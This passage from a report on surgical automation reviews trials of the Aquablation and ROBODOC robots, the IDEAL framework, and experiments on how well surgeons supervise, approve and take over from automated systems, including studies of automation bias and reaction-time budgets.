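Both operations worked well. The waterjet group had significantly fewer safety events, almost entirely because fewer men had lasting loss of ejaculation. The safety measure combined complications of grade 2 or above, which usually need at least drug treatment, with lasting problems of ejaculation, erection or continence. Complications of grade 2 or above were about equally common in the two groups. Preserving ejaculation matters because about four in five of the men were sexually active, but it does not make the waterjet safer in general. The waterjet group also lost significantly more blood.

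### What "non-inferior" means

A superiority trial tests whether one treatment is better than another. A non-inferiority trial tests whether the new treatment could be worse by more than a margin chosen in advance. If *d* is the improvement with the robot minus the improvement with the surgeon, and Δ is the margin, the robot passes when

lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for *d* > −Δ

In WATER, the non-inferiority margin (Δ) was 4.7 points on the symptom score. The waterjet group improved by 1.8 points more than the comparison group, with a confidence interval, calculated from the published significance test, of about −0.6 to 4.2. The whole interval lies above −4.7, so the waterjet was non-inferior. The interval also includes zero, so the trial did not show that the waterjet relieved symptoms better.

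The margin was generous. Patients typically notice a change of about 3 points on this score, so a treatment could have passed while leaving men noticeably worse off than the standard operation would have. The waterjet would have passed even with a margin of 1 point. The margin still deserves as much scrutiny as the result, because a suturing robot may pass only if the margin is generous.

Non-inferiority is a sensible aim when the new treatment has another advantage, such as fewer side effects. A robot that equalled a good surgeon might still be worthwhile if it gave the same result in every hospital.

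### Five years later

In *Five-year outcomes for Aquablation therapy compared to TURP* (Gilling, Barber and colleagues, 2022), symptom scores five years after surgery were 15.1 points better than before surgery in the waterjet group and 13.2 points better in the standard resection group. Chance could easily explain the difference between the groups.

The five-year paper also reports that men in the waterjet group were 51% less likely to need further treatment for their prostate (7 of 116, against 8 of 65 in the standard group). But six of the seven men in the waterjet group had another operation, while seven of the eight in the standard group only started medication. Repeat operations were therefore more common in the waterjet group, at 5.2% against 1.5%. There were too few events for either comparison to be reliable, but a man choosing between the two procedures would probably want to know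 that the type of further treatment differed.

The later results are also weaker evidence than the early ones, because patients learned after three years which operation they had had, and the COVID-19 pandemic reduced attendance at the last two annual visits. AquaBeam's manufacturer funded the study, and six investigators had consulted for the company.

### Was it the robot or the water?

AquaBeam differs from standard resection in that it cuts without heat, a motor moves the cutting tool, and the surgeon maps the whole cut on ultrasound beforehand. The WATER trial compared the two procedures as a whole, so it cannot show directly how much each difference contributed to the results.

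Both the absence of heat and the mapped contour could explain why fewer men lost ejaculation after the waterjet than after standard resection. Gilling and colleagues attribute the loss after standard resection to heat damage to the ejaculatory ducts. They suggest that the waterjet did better because its programmed contour avoids the area around the ducts. In the waterjet group, 7% of men lost ejaculation when the surgeon used no cautery afterwards, compared with 16% when the surgeon did. This suggests that heat plays a part, but the difference was not statistically significant, and surgeons may have used cautery in harder operations.

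The contour also left more tissue in place, so prostate volume fell less. A surgeon who spared the same tissue with an ordinary loop might preserve some of the same function without a robot. Comparisons with laser enucleation, in which the surgeon peels out the overgrown tissue with a hand-guided laser, show the same trade-off. *Aquablation versus laser enucleation of the prostate for benign prostatic hyperplasia* (Jarai, Elmekresh and colleagues, 2026) pooled five studies with 845 patients. The risk of ejaculatory problems was about a fifth as high with the waterjet as with the laser, but the waterjet left 23 mL more prostate behind and urine flow was 5.7 mL per second weaker. Symptom scores did not differ significantly. Only one of the five studies was randomised, and only in part.

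The faster cutting is easier to attribute to automation. In WATER, each extra gram of prostate added 0.3 minutes to a surgeon's cutting time but only 0.04 minutes to the robot's. This is what we would expect from a machine that sweeps through a planned volume at a set rate, though the jet may also cut faster than a loop. The saving made little difference to the length of the operation, because setting up the robot and stopping the bleeding took most of the time.

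Results also varied little between the 17 sites, although 14 had never used the device before. Automation may have made the result depend less on the surgeon's skill, but this evidence is only suggestive. The sites had treated 19 men as practice cases before randomisation began, and the groups at each site were too small to reveal any but large differences.

The extra bleeding probably occurs because a waterjet leaves small vessels open, whereas a heated loop seals them as it cuts. The surgeon has to stop the bleeding by hand once the robot has finished, and the method used seems to matter a great deal. *A systematic review and meta‐analysis on the safety and efficacy of Aquablation* (Chan, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) covered 15 studies with 1,580 patients. When surgeons relied on traction, pulling a catheter balloon against the wound, 8.4% of patients needed a transfusion, compared with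 1.5% when they cauterised the bleeding points at the neck of the bladder. Surgeons changed methods around 2020, so growing experience may account for part of the improvement. Even so, one of the main risks of the automated step depended heavily on the manual step that followed it, and a trial of the robot's cutting alone would not have shown this.

A trial could better isolate the effect of automation by giving both groups the same waterjet and ultrasound plan, and having a motor steer the jet in one group and a surgeon in the other.

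### ROBODOC and the better-fitting hip

To fit an artificial hip, a surgeon hollows out the top of the thigh bone and pushes the implant's stem into the cavity. Surgeons normally shape the cavity with hand-held rasps. The ROBODOC robot mills it to a plan, and its supporters expected the closer fit to give patients a better hip. By 2003 robotic hip replacement was common in Europe, but Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003) wrote in *Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement* that no prospective study had shown that benefit. They randomly assigned 154 patients to robotic or manual implantation.

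| | Robot | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 74 | 80 |
| Switched to manual surgery after the system failed | 13 (18%) | Not applicable |
| Average time | 107 min | 82 min |
| Average difference in leg length | 1.8 mm | 9.6 mm |
| Average tilt of the stem in the bone | 0.34° | 0.84° |
| Dislocations | 11 of 61 (18%) | 3 of 80 (4%) |
| Repeat surgery for dislocation or limping | 8 of 61 (13%) | 0 of 78 |

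The robot was clearly more accurate. Patients treated with it also had better hip function scores on one of three scales at six months and on two at a year, but by two years the scores no longer differed on any scale. Far more of the patients treated with the robot had dislocated their new hip.

In every repeat operation, the surgeons found a torn tendon of the gluteus medius, a muscle that steadies the hip. Honl and colleagues believed that muscle damage during the robotic operations caused the extra dislocations. The robot's plan covered the shape of the bone, and the accuracy measurements covered the implant's position, so neither would have shown a muscle injury on the way to the bone. Patients injured in ROBODOC operations later sued, but the clinical trial does not show who was at fault.

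The dislocation figures leave out the 13 patients whose operations surgeons finished by hand. An intention-to-treat analysis, which counts every patient in their assigned group, would include all 74. Even if none of the 13 had a dislocation, the rate in the robot group would have been 15%, still four times the rate after manual surgery. Leaving such patients out can also make a robot look better than it is if surgeons tend to take over the hardest operations.

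Other trials of the same robot had more favourable results but showed little benefit. Nakahara, Nakamura and colleagues (2018) randomised 130 patients and found similar hip function and implant survival over ten years (*Does Robotic Milling For Stem Implantation in Cementless THA Result in Improved Outcomes ...*). For knees, *New Technologies in Knee Arthroplasty* cites a comparison of ROBODOC with conventional surgery that found no difference in function, loosening, implant survival or complications after at least ten years.

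Ron, Shapira and colleagues (2025) reviewed 13 studies in *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty*. Two of the studies, both of ROBODOC, reported better results on some patient-reported scores after at least two years. In one of these, surgeons using hand rasps broke five patients' thigh bones during the operation, an injury that gentler milling might prevent. But the 13 studies used 15 different patient-reported scores, and a team that tests several scores will sometimes find a significant difference by chance.

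A later pooled analysis of randomised trials, *Comparison of Surgical Time, Short-term Adverse Events, and Implant Placement Accuracy*, found dislocations in 4.4% of robotic hip replacements and 0.7% of manual ones. There were only 12 dislocations in the robotic group, and Honl and colleagues had reported 11 in their trial. The analysis probably includes that trial, and if so, nearly all of the excess comes from one group of surgeons using one early machine.

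Newer evidence on robotic hip replacement does little to settle the matter, because all the studies since 2018 in Ron and colleagues' review used Mako, a robot arm that the surgeon moves by hand within limits set by the software. Their results concern guidance rather than automated milling. In *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty* (2017), Liow, Chin and colleagues still found little high-quality long-term evidence for knee replacement with ROBODOC's successor.

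### Why accuracy was not enough

The ROBODOC trials suggest two reasons why improving the measured results of surgery may not help patients. The robot may cause a harm that nobody is measuring, as with the torn tendons. Or the surgeon's result may already be good enough that patients can't feel any improvement. Half a degree of tilt in an implant's stem is small, and many people live comfortably with slightly unequal legs.

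In the prostate studies, by contrast, patients whose surgeons used the laser had a much stronger urine flow than those treated by the robot, but did not report significantly better symptoms.

If a dental implant robot drills more accurately than a dentist, the extra accuracy could matter next to a nerve or in a narrow gap between two teeth. Elsewhere in the jaw it may make little difference, because most implants that dentists place by hand last for many years. Showing that the robot's implants last longer would take a large trial.

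Even stitch spacing, like good alignment of a hip stem, is a sign of technical accuracy. It is reasonable to measure spacing in bench tests of automated suturing, but a trial in patients should count leaks.

### A trial of automated bowel suturing

If a robot like STAR were ready for trials in patients who need a piece of bowel removed, the surgeon would first cut out the diseased part and check that the two remaining ends were within the robot's stated operating domain. A computer would then randomly assign the patient to the robot or the control group. Randomising at this point excludes patients whom the robot could not have treated, but the trial would have to report how many there were, because a robot that suits one patient in five is much less useful than one that suits four in five.

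The right control depends on what the trial is for. A hospital deciding whether to buy the robot needs a comparison with its usual method, which is often a stapler. A trial meant to isolate the effect of automation needs a control group in which surgeons teleoperate the same suturing tool. WATER had no such group, so it could not separate the effect of the robot from the effect of the water jet.

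The main outcome would be a leak within 30 days that needed treatment. Patients would not know how the surgeon or robot had made the join, and neither would the panel that judged whether a leak had occurred. The number of patients in each group follows from a standard formula:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *D*²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the expected leak rates in the two groups. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a two-sided significance level of 5% and an 80% chance of success if the assumptions hold. *D* is the difference that a superiority trial should be able to detect, or the margin in a non-inferiority trial with equal expected leak rates.

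| Aim | Expected leak rates (control, robot) | *D* | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the robot halves leaks | 10%, 5% | 5 points | 432 |
| Show that the robot halves leaks | 5%, 2.5% | 2.5 points | 903 |
| Show that the robot is not much worse | 5%, 5% | 3 points | 829 |
| Show that the robot is not much worse | 5%, 5% | 2 points | 1,865 |

The design in the third row is probably the most realistic for a first large trial. Allowing for 5% of patients lost to follow-up, it would need about 873 patients in each group, or 1,746 in all, nearly ten times as many as WATER. Even if the robot passed, its true leak rate might be almost 8%. Tightening the margin to 2 percentage points would more than double the number of patients needed. A superiority trial could be smaller if it enrolled patients at higher risk of a leak, but many of them may have the swollen or fragile bowel that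 the robot handles worst.

Takeovers by surgeons can hide a robot's worse results. If 9% of the joins the robot completes leak, compared with 5% of surgeons' joins, and surgeons take over a third of the robot's operations with their usual results, about 7.7% of joins in the robot group would leak. That is 2.7 points above the control group and inside the 3-point margin, although the robot's own joins were 4 points worse. An intention-to-treat analysis correctly describes what happens to patients in a hospital that uses the robot with takeovers. To show the robot's own performance, the trial should also report the results of joins the robot finished alone and the reasons for every takeover.

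Each surgeon would need practice cases first, as in the WATER trial, and an independent committee should be able to stop the trial early. For example, if 6 of the first 40 robotic joins leaked, a plan to do hundreds more would be little reason to continue.

### The IDEAL framework

A group of surgeons and methodologists published the IDEAL framework in 2009. It describes the steps that should come before and after a large trial, such as one with 1,700 patients. Its name stands for idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study.

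| Stage | What the researchers need to find out | What they usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Whether the procedure is possible in a person | Report the first few patients in full |
| Development | How best to do it | Treat a small series and record every change in technique |
| Exploration | Whether other surgeons can do it, and what a trial should measure | Run a larger study at several hospitals and track learning |
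| Assessment | How it compares with current treatment | Run a randomised trial where possible |
| Long-term study | Whether rare or late problems appear | Follow patients through registries |

A later version for devices adds a stage of laboratory and animal testing at the beginning.

AquaBeam followed roughly this path. Small studies came first, including one that treated 47 men in India in 2014 and 2015, and WATER began enrolling in October 2015. ROBODOC did not follow it, because European hospitals were widely using the robot, which was first used in a hip operation in 1992, before Honl and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial. An exploration stage in which researchers carefully examined patients' walking and muscle strength might have revealed the tendon injuries while far fewer patients were at risk.

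The framework suits a learned policy less well, because developers can retrain the policy overnight. If a new version handles the needle differently, results from the old version may not apply, and the robot arguably belongs back in the development stage. Freezing the software for the length of a trial would solve this, but the tested version may be several years old when the results appear.

### First operations on cataracts

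In cataract surgery, the surgeon removes the eye's clouded lens through a tiny cut and replaces it with an artificial one. In October 2025 Uday Devgan, an eye surgeon in Los Angeles, performed cataract operations with Polaris, a robot made by Horizon Surgical Systems. Krader's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* describes them as the first robotic cataract operations in humans. Polaris images the eye with a three-dimensional camera and optical coherence tomography, which uses light to measure depth inside tissue. AI software identifies the parts of the eye in these images and helps guide the robot's arms.

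Devgan operated on ten eyes. He controlled the robot throughout five of the operations. In the other five, he controlled it for part of the time and supervised it for the rest. Krader does not report which steps the robot performed under his supervision.

Devgan said that there were no complications and that the patients' vision was excellent. This is the surgeon's own account, and with no complications in five patients, the true rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. By June 2026 Horizon had added a second arm that works inside the eye, so the first results do not fully describe the current version. In IDEAL's terms, Polaris is moving from the idea stage to the development stage.

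Devgan is "100% certain" that he will see an autonomous robot outperform the top 1% of cataract surgeons during his career. Cataract surgery is a good candidate for automation because it is short and standardised, and the eye is easy to image. But very good surgeons already have few serious complications, so proving that a robot has fewer would take thousands of patients.

### Learned systems in patients

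As of early December 2026, no published study seems to describe a robot using a learned policy to suture or dissect soft tissue in a patient. A company could have done this in a few patients without publishing the results.

In operations on people, machine learning is used mainly to recognise things, such as surgical tools for the Maestro robot's moving camera. AquaBeam cuts soft tissue in patients along a contour drawn by the surgeon, and Lee and colleagues found no mention of machine learning in its FDA documents or marketing. Polaris may come closest to using machine learning to control movement in patients, because its AI helps guide instruments inside the eye, but it is unclear whether a learned policy generates any of the movements. The learned policies that have clipped or cut living tissue by themselves did so in pigs and rabbits.

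In November 2025 the US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) was planning a programme to develop microrobots that would perform part or all of various surgical procedures autonomously, according to BioWorld. The aim is to relieve a shortage of medical services.

If the robot does only part of a procedure, a surgeon still has to do the rest. If it does the whole procedure but a specialist must watch from beside the patient, specialists' time still limits how many patients can be treated. Devgan does not expect cataract robots to solve shortages by replacing surgeons, but he expects some surgeons to supervise from thousands of miles away. Remote supervision could bring operations to places that have no specialist. It would also make takeover harder, because someone at the bedside would have to be able to make the patient safe if the robot stopped and the connection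 failed.

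## Experiments on surgeons as supervisors

A surgeon who supervises a robot has to approve its plan, watch it work and take over if something goes wrong, and can fail at any of these tasks. The surgeon may approve a bad plan because the mistake is hard to see, or because the last fifty plans were good. While the robot sews, the surgeon may be watching the needle and miss a problem with the thread. A surgeon who notices a problem may stop the robot too late, or have to continue by hand with the instruments in an awkward position.

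### Approving a wrong incision line

Morais, Godbole and colleagues (*Surgical Endoscopy*, 2026) tested how well surgeons reject bad advice. They showed 19 surgeons 20 still images from robotic gallbladder operations, with lines that suggested where to cut. The lines came from a mock AI, so the team could decide which ones would be wrong. The surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong suggestions (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones, according to STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a newsletter summary. Overall, 65.4% of their decisions were right.

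These percentages imply about 231 decisions in total:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct line (about 160) | 123 | 37 |
| Wrong line (71) | 43 | 28 |

A surgeon who accepted every line without looking would have been right about 69% of the time, slightly more often than the surgeons who looked. Accuracy is a crude measure here, though, because accepting a bad line could injure the bile duct, whereas rejecting a good one wastes a few seconds.

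If a robot proposed a wrong cut 5% of the time and surgeons judged its plans as they judged these images, about 4% of the plans they approved would still be wrong, and they would reject almost a quarter of the good ones. If surgeons caught only 39% of dangerous errors, a gallbladder robot could make such errors in no more than about 0.5% of operations to keep injuries at 0.3%. Ruling out a higher error rate would take about 600 operations without a dangerous error, six times the earlier figure for surgeons who catch nine in ten.

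The acceptance rates don't show how much of this was automation bias, because a surgeon might accept a wrong line out of trust in the AI or might have cut in the same place without advice. Separating the two requires a comparison with unaided judgement on the same images. A mammography study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* came closer to measuring the effect of the advice. Readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, so the AI had apparently changed where they looked as well as what they concluded.

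Judging a cutting line from a still image is harder in some ways than judging it during an operation, when a surgeon who doubts the line can move the camera or pull on the tissue to see whether a plane opens up. Other features of the experiment probably made errors easier to catch than they would be in a hospital. Nearly a third of the lines were wrong, so the surgeons were often reminded to be suspicious. A surgeon who has watched a robot make hundreds of good cuts has no such reminders, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

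A mock AI also can't show which mistakes a real one would make. Real software is likely to fail on inflamed or bloody anatomy, where surgeons have the most trouble too. No one's health depended on the answers, either. Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* that laboratory findings may not carry over to the operating room, because people perceive and behave differently when they think more is at stake.

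The 60.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what would happen in surgery, but it is still good evidence against assuming that approval catches most errors.

### When approval works

The supervisor of the kidney tumour robot rejected 20 plans and approved 77. It was probably easier to check whether a circle in these plans surrounded a tumour than whether one of the incision lines followed a hidden boundary.

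Checking alignment seems harder. Before a robot drills into a spine, software has to match an earlier scan to X-ray images from the operating room. Cho and colleagues tested several ways of displaying the match. Users could tell larger errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not well enough to verify the alignment reliably, and work on the pelvis gave similar results. Automatic checking also had problems, and one method that Cho and colleagues reviewed failed in more than 6% of cases, even in the one application its developers designed it for.

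Showing the surgeon why the software chose a plan may help, but explanations may also persuade people of something false. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a test in which six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms, first unaided, then with AI advice, then with advice and a heatmap of the image regions behind it. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, which kept them plausible. The radiologists often followed the altered advice, and according to the article, AI can make an error more persuasive. A better surgical approval screen would show something the surgeon can check independently, such as the measured distance from the planned cut to the bile duct.

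### Watching a robot that is working well

Most experiments on workload have found that automation helps. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025) tabulates several, done in simulators, on phantoms or on ex vivo tissue. In one, a robot detected and sucked away blood, and users reported significantly lower workload on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about mental and physical effort. In another, ten people using a camera that adapted to the phase of the task finished almost 25% faster than with the standard set-up and reported less workload. A camera that followed the surgeon's instruments helped less experienced surgeons more than experts.

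A separate suction experiment also found that work was faster and perceived mental demand was lower with a semi-autonomous assistant than when the surgeon teleoperated the suction tool (*A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery*). This is expected, because the assistant took over a whole task. The system also estimated the surgeon's workload from brain activity and eye movements, with about 80% accuracy, and started suction when the workload was high. Developers could in principle use the same sensors to slow a robot when its supervisor seems distracted, but with about one estimate in five wrong, the robot would often slow down unnecessarily.

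These results come from experiments in which the automation worked and the surgeon was still operating. Supervising an automated suture is different because the surgeon has little to do until something fails. A surgeon who reports low workload during the first twenty stitches could be relieved or bored, and a questionnaire about effort cannot show whether that surgeon would notice a bad twenty-first stitch. The eye-surgery study *Evaluation of (Shared) Autonomy in Robot‐Assisted Vitreoretinal Surgery Using a Surgical Model* shows how easily an experiment can leave out supervision. It measured the performance and workload of expert surgeons who positioned a needle by hand, by teleoperation and with robotic assistance, but evaluated fully autonomous positioning in a separate experiment.

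Surgeons may also come to trust a robot faster than they should. In a non-surgical teleoperation task, people trusted the robot more when it had more autonomy, although they had less control (*Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust in Teleoperated Trajectory*, 2024). They also followed the required path more accurately with its help, and those who struggled with the path trusted the robot less. If surgeons behave similarly, their trust will depend on how well the task has gone so far, which is weak evidence of how the robot will perform on unusual anatomy it has not been used on.

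The surgeon's view also matters. STAR's operator supervised using a two-dimensional view, which Saeidi and colleagues considered sufficient because the software handled the three-dimensional measurements. The camera could not show that view normally while it was projecting patterns to measure the tissue. Yet the operator's main job was to spot stitches that had missed one of the two layers of bowel, which is partly an error of depth.

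In *How Does Robotic-Assisted Surgery Change OR Safety Culture?*, Clanahan and Awad (2023) describe how surgeons at a console lose normal visual and auditory exchanges with the team. Marano and colleagues add that a surgeon can have an excellent close-up view but poor awareness of the whole system. They distinguish perceiving a cue, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. A supervisor needs all three, because a slowly tightening thread looks harmless to someone who has not predicted where it will pull.

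One way to keep the surgeon attentive is to have the surgeon control part of the movement. Cho and colleagues cite a study of drilling for spinal screws in which the surgeon and robot shared control, with force feedback, a display of the planned path and software that modelled the surgeon's visual attention. The surgeon and robot together outperformed either one alone. Shared control is a serious alternative to supervised autonomy for short, dangerous movements, though it does not free the surgeon's hands.

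### Taking over

After pressing a stop button to take over from the robot, the surgeon has to work out what the robot was doing, where the instruments are and what is under tension before continuing by hand or making the patient safe.

Few experiments have timed surgeons taking over from an automated suturing or dissection robot, so the best available figures come from driving. According to *Situation Awareness at Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (2020), drivers typically take between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to regain control from an automated car when the situation is not critical. A surgeon who is already watching the robot should be near the fast end of that range, at least for stopping it. Continuing the task may be harder than taking hold of a familiar steering wheel, because the needle may already be partway through the tissue.

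A surgical emergency may also require the team to remove the robot. *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery* describes simulated cardiac arrests with two robotic systems. Detaching the da Vinci from the patient took 20.8 seconds on average, compared with 41.0 seconds for the other system. Over three rounds of practice, the average time to begin chest compressions fell from 58.2 to 31.8 seconds. Both robots were teleoperated, but an automated one would stand in the same place and obstruct the team just as much.

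Surgeons already supervise trainees, who, like robots, can make mistakes. *Effects of communication delay in the dual cockpit remote robotic surgery system* describes an experiment in which eight pairs, each a specialist and a trainee, operated on two pigs through linked consoles. The researchers raised the communication delay from 0 to 200 milliseconds in the same order each time, so its effect is mixed with the effect of practice. The specialists intervened at points agreed in advance, so the experiment did not test whether they would notice an unexpected error. The design would be good for studying supervised autonomy if a control policy took the trainee's place and the researchers introduced faults without telling the specialist when.

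### The time budget

The distance formula used earlier for an automated stitch, *d* = *v*(*t*ₕ + *t*ₘ), also applies here. At 50 mm per second, the controller's limit in the rabbit appendix operations, an instrument travels 50 mm while a surgeon takes one second to react. The surgeons who recorded the training data sometimes moved their instruments at 110 mm per second, but a surgeon moving an instrument by hand already knows what it is about to do.

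The machine adds its own delay. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, the endoscope's image arrived 55 milliseconds late. The robot arm took 85 milliseconds to start responding to a command and then caught up gradually, with a time constant of 205 milliseconds. An arm in steady motion therefore trails its commands by about 290 milliseconds, and after the commands stop it travels as far as it would have in 290 milliseconds at its steady speed. The image and arm delays add up to a *t*ₘ of about 0.35 seconds, although an emergency brake might act faster than an ordinary command.

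If the nearest structure that the robot must not touch is *m* millimetres away, the surgeon has to react within

*t*ₕ < *m*/*v* − *t*ₘ

The table applies this to a structure 5 mm away, and gives the travel after a one-second reaction.

| Speed | Travel during the reaction | Travel with machine delays | Time available to react | Time to cover 100 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mm/s | 50 mm | 67 mm | None | 2 s |
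| 10 mm/s | 10 mm | 13 mm | 0.2 s | 10 s |
| 2 mm/s | 2 mm | 2.7 mm | 2.2 s | 50 s |
| 1 mm/s | 1 mm | 1.3 mm | 4.7 s | 100 s |

If the instrument moves at 50 mm per second, even a surgeon with instant reflexes could not protect that structure. This is the first risk on Agler's list, an error that the machine carries out before anyone can interrupt it. At 2 mm per second, an attentive surgeon has a reasonable chance of preventing the injury. But if the supervisor reacted as slowly as the slowest drivers, the instrument would travel more than 50 mm even at 2 mm per second, so no practical speed limit can make up for a supervisor who has stopped watching.

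### Ways to gain time

| Measure | Effect on the time budget | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Reduces the distance travelled per second | A longer operation, with more uneventful time to watch |
| Approval point | Holds the robot still while the surgeon decides | Seconds for each approval, and a risk of approving by habit |
| No-go zone | Lets software stop the robot without waiting for the surgeon | Work to mark and check the zone, and some tissue out of reach |
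| Warning of uncertainty | Starts the surgeon's reaction before the error | False alarms |

A speed limit adds the least time when it applies only near tissue. Moving 90 mm at 50 mm per second and the last 10 mm at 2 mm per second takes about 7 seconds, while moving the whole 100 mm at the slower speed takes 50 seconds.

No-go zones are virtual boundaries that an instrument cannot cross. According to Cho and colleagues, they work only if the robot's coordinates match the patient's anatomy accurately. Suppose software locates a vessel to within 3 mm and stops the arm when the instrument reaches the boundary. At 50 mm per second, the arm would overshoot by about 14.5 mm, so the boundary would have to be about 17.5 mm from the vessel, which would rule out much of the surgery near it. At 2 mm per second, 3.6 mm would be enough. Software that checks each command before sending it can avoid most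 of the overshoot, but it can't correct an error in the vessel's estimated position.

Warnings need to come early enough to act on. *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2020) describes a monitor that first recognises the current gesture and then looks for errors typical of it. On recorded and simulated tasks, its F1 score was 0.88 for moving blocks and 0.76 for suturing. F1 combines the share of unsafe events that a monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are right, and its maximum is 1. The average reaction windows were 1.69 seconds for moving blocks and 0.057 seconds for suturing. If those windows are the time left to act, a surgeon could respond to the block-moving warning but not the suturing one. An automatic stop would also be too late for suturing on the rabbit study's arm, which takes 0.085 seconds to begin responding.

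False alarms can easily outnumber real ones. If 1% of stitches are bad, and a monitor catches three quarters of them but also flags 5% of the good ones, almost nine alarms in ten will be false.

A system can also divide control between the operator and the robot according to its confidence in each. In *A Confidence-Based Shared Control Strategy for the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR)* (2018), researchers had an operator and the robot cut patterns in pig fat with blood covering part of the line. They measured how well each tracked the pattern, modeled how far to trust each, and used these models to divide control. Compared with purely manual control, cutting accuracy improved by 6.4% and the operator's work time fell to 44%. This is one of the few experiments that reduced the human's work without relying on the human to spot every failure. However, blood on a flat pattern is a fairly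 predictable problem, and the robot's confidence would be of little use if it were high when the robot was wrong.

### Every stitch or the whole plan?

Approving every stitch lets the surgeon object before the needle fires. How much this helps depends on how many bad stitches the surgeon catches. If 2% of planned stitches were bad, a join of 24 stitches would have a 38% chance of containing at least one. A surgeon who caught 39% of them, as in the incision experiment, would reduce that chance to 25%, and one who caught 90% would reduce it to about 5%.

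In STAR's operations on pigs, about a third of the approved stitches still needed correcting, which suggests that approval alone leaves many errors. Approval may have prevented other errors, but the operator couldn't see everything that mattered, such as whether both layers of bowel were properly in the suturing tool's jaw.

It is unclear how much time approving a whole plan saves. In the pigs, planning took an average of 8.5 minutes per join and supervision 10.2 minutes, or about 52 seconds per stitch in total. On artificial bowel, where the operator approved whole plans, replanning and supervision took 19.7 minutes, or about 50 seconds per stitch. The comparison is imperfect because the team deliberately moved the artificial bowel during suturing and reduced the number of replanning steps in the pigs. Still, correcting and replanning seem to have taken more time than giving approval.

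The better argument for approving the plan as a whole is that a surgeon can examine a single plan properly. An operator who had to approve each stitch would see about 49 good stitches for every bad one at an error rate of 2%, and pressing the button could become a reflex.

As a compromise, the robot could ask for the surgeon's approval only at difficult stitches, but these are hard to identify in advance. Corners accounted for 12 of STAR's 20 corrections on artificial bowel, but only 14 of 29 in live pigs. A rule that required approval only at corners would have missed just over half of the problems in the pigs.

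Approving the whole plan in advance makes sense once the robot can measure the conditions that make a stitch safe and pause when one is not met. STAR already checks whether tissue has moved, but it would also need a sensor to confirm that both layers are in the jaw. The surgeon would then decide on a few doubtful stitches instead of two dozen routine ones. Until robots have such sensors, approving each stitch is the safer choice in a patient, even if it catches fewer errors than its designers hope.

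### Losing manual skill

Evidence from colonoscopy supports the worry that doctors who rely on automation get worse at working without it. A study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* found that endoscopists who had used AI to find abnormalities in the bowel detected fewer of them once the AI was no longer available (Fortune, 2025). Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and speculated that overreliance on AI was part of the cause.

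The effect may not be the same size in surgery, because finding a polyp depends on perception, while sewing bowel also takes practised hands. But a supervising surgeon would lose more practice than those endoscopists, who still handled the instrument themselves. The surgeon would also have to take over when the work was hardest. After letting a robot do the easy joins for two years, a surgeon might have to sew by hand only when the bowel was swollen or bleeding.

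*Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance*, a review of human factors, recommends that doctors keep enough manual skill to intervene. To maintain that skill, a hospital could reserve a share of routine cases for manual surgery or require regular simulator practice, though the right amount of either is unknown.

### Training and certifying supervisors

The same review says supervisors should learn the system's operating limits, how it fails, how far to rely on it and when to take over. General lessons about AI are probably not enough. The newsletter AI-Rx describes a test of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to spot their errors. Half then received ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate mistakes in three of six diagnostic cases, and the mistakes still swayed them. The newsletter concludes that training doesn't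 prevent automation bias, but this is too strong because the test had no untrained group for comparison. The training may have reduced the bias without removing it.

Rehearsing a specific emergency has better support. The resuscitation teams nearly halved their time to chest compressions over three rounds and followed the required steps more closely. Desir, Gopal and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Malfunction Checklist*, took a similar approach to equipment faults. They used operating-room recordings and service histories to identify the da Vinci's most frequent malfunctions, wrote a checklist for them, and tested it in a randomised simulation trial with 31 residents and senior surgeons. Developers of automated robots could likewise build training scenarios from logged takeovers.

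*White paper robotic cholecystectomy* (2026) finds that credentialing is inconsistent and training is poorly standardised even for today's robotic gallbladder surgery, in which the surgeon controls the instruments. Certifying surgeons to supervise an automated system would require an additional test, in which they supervise simulated operations with unannounced faults. Examiners could record how many faults surgeons catch in time, how often they stop the robot unnecessarily, and whether they can finish the task by hand.

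Testing every surgeon to a high statistical standard would be impractical. To show with 95% confidence that they catch more than nine faults in ten, a surgeon would have to catch 29 faults out of 29. If only one stitch in 20 were faulty, so that faults stayed reasonably surprising, the surgeon would have to supervise about 580 stitches, or 24 complete joins. That would take about 24 hours at STAR's pace. A manufacturer could instead measure the catch rate across many surgeons before selling the robot, and hospitals could use a shorter test to identify surgeons who clearly cannot supervise it.

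## Adverse event reports and other data from routine use

If an injury happens once in a thousand operations, a trial like WATER, with 116 men in its waterjet group, has about an 11% chance of including even one case. Such injuries are usually discovered after hospitals start using a device, through reports to regulators, recalls, patient registries and insurance records.

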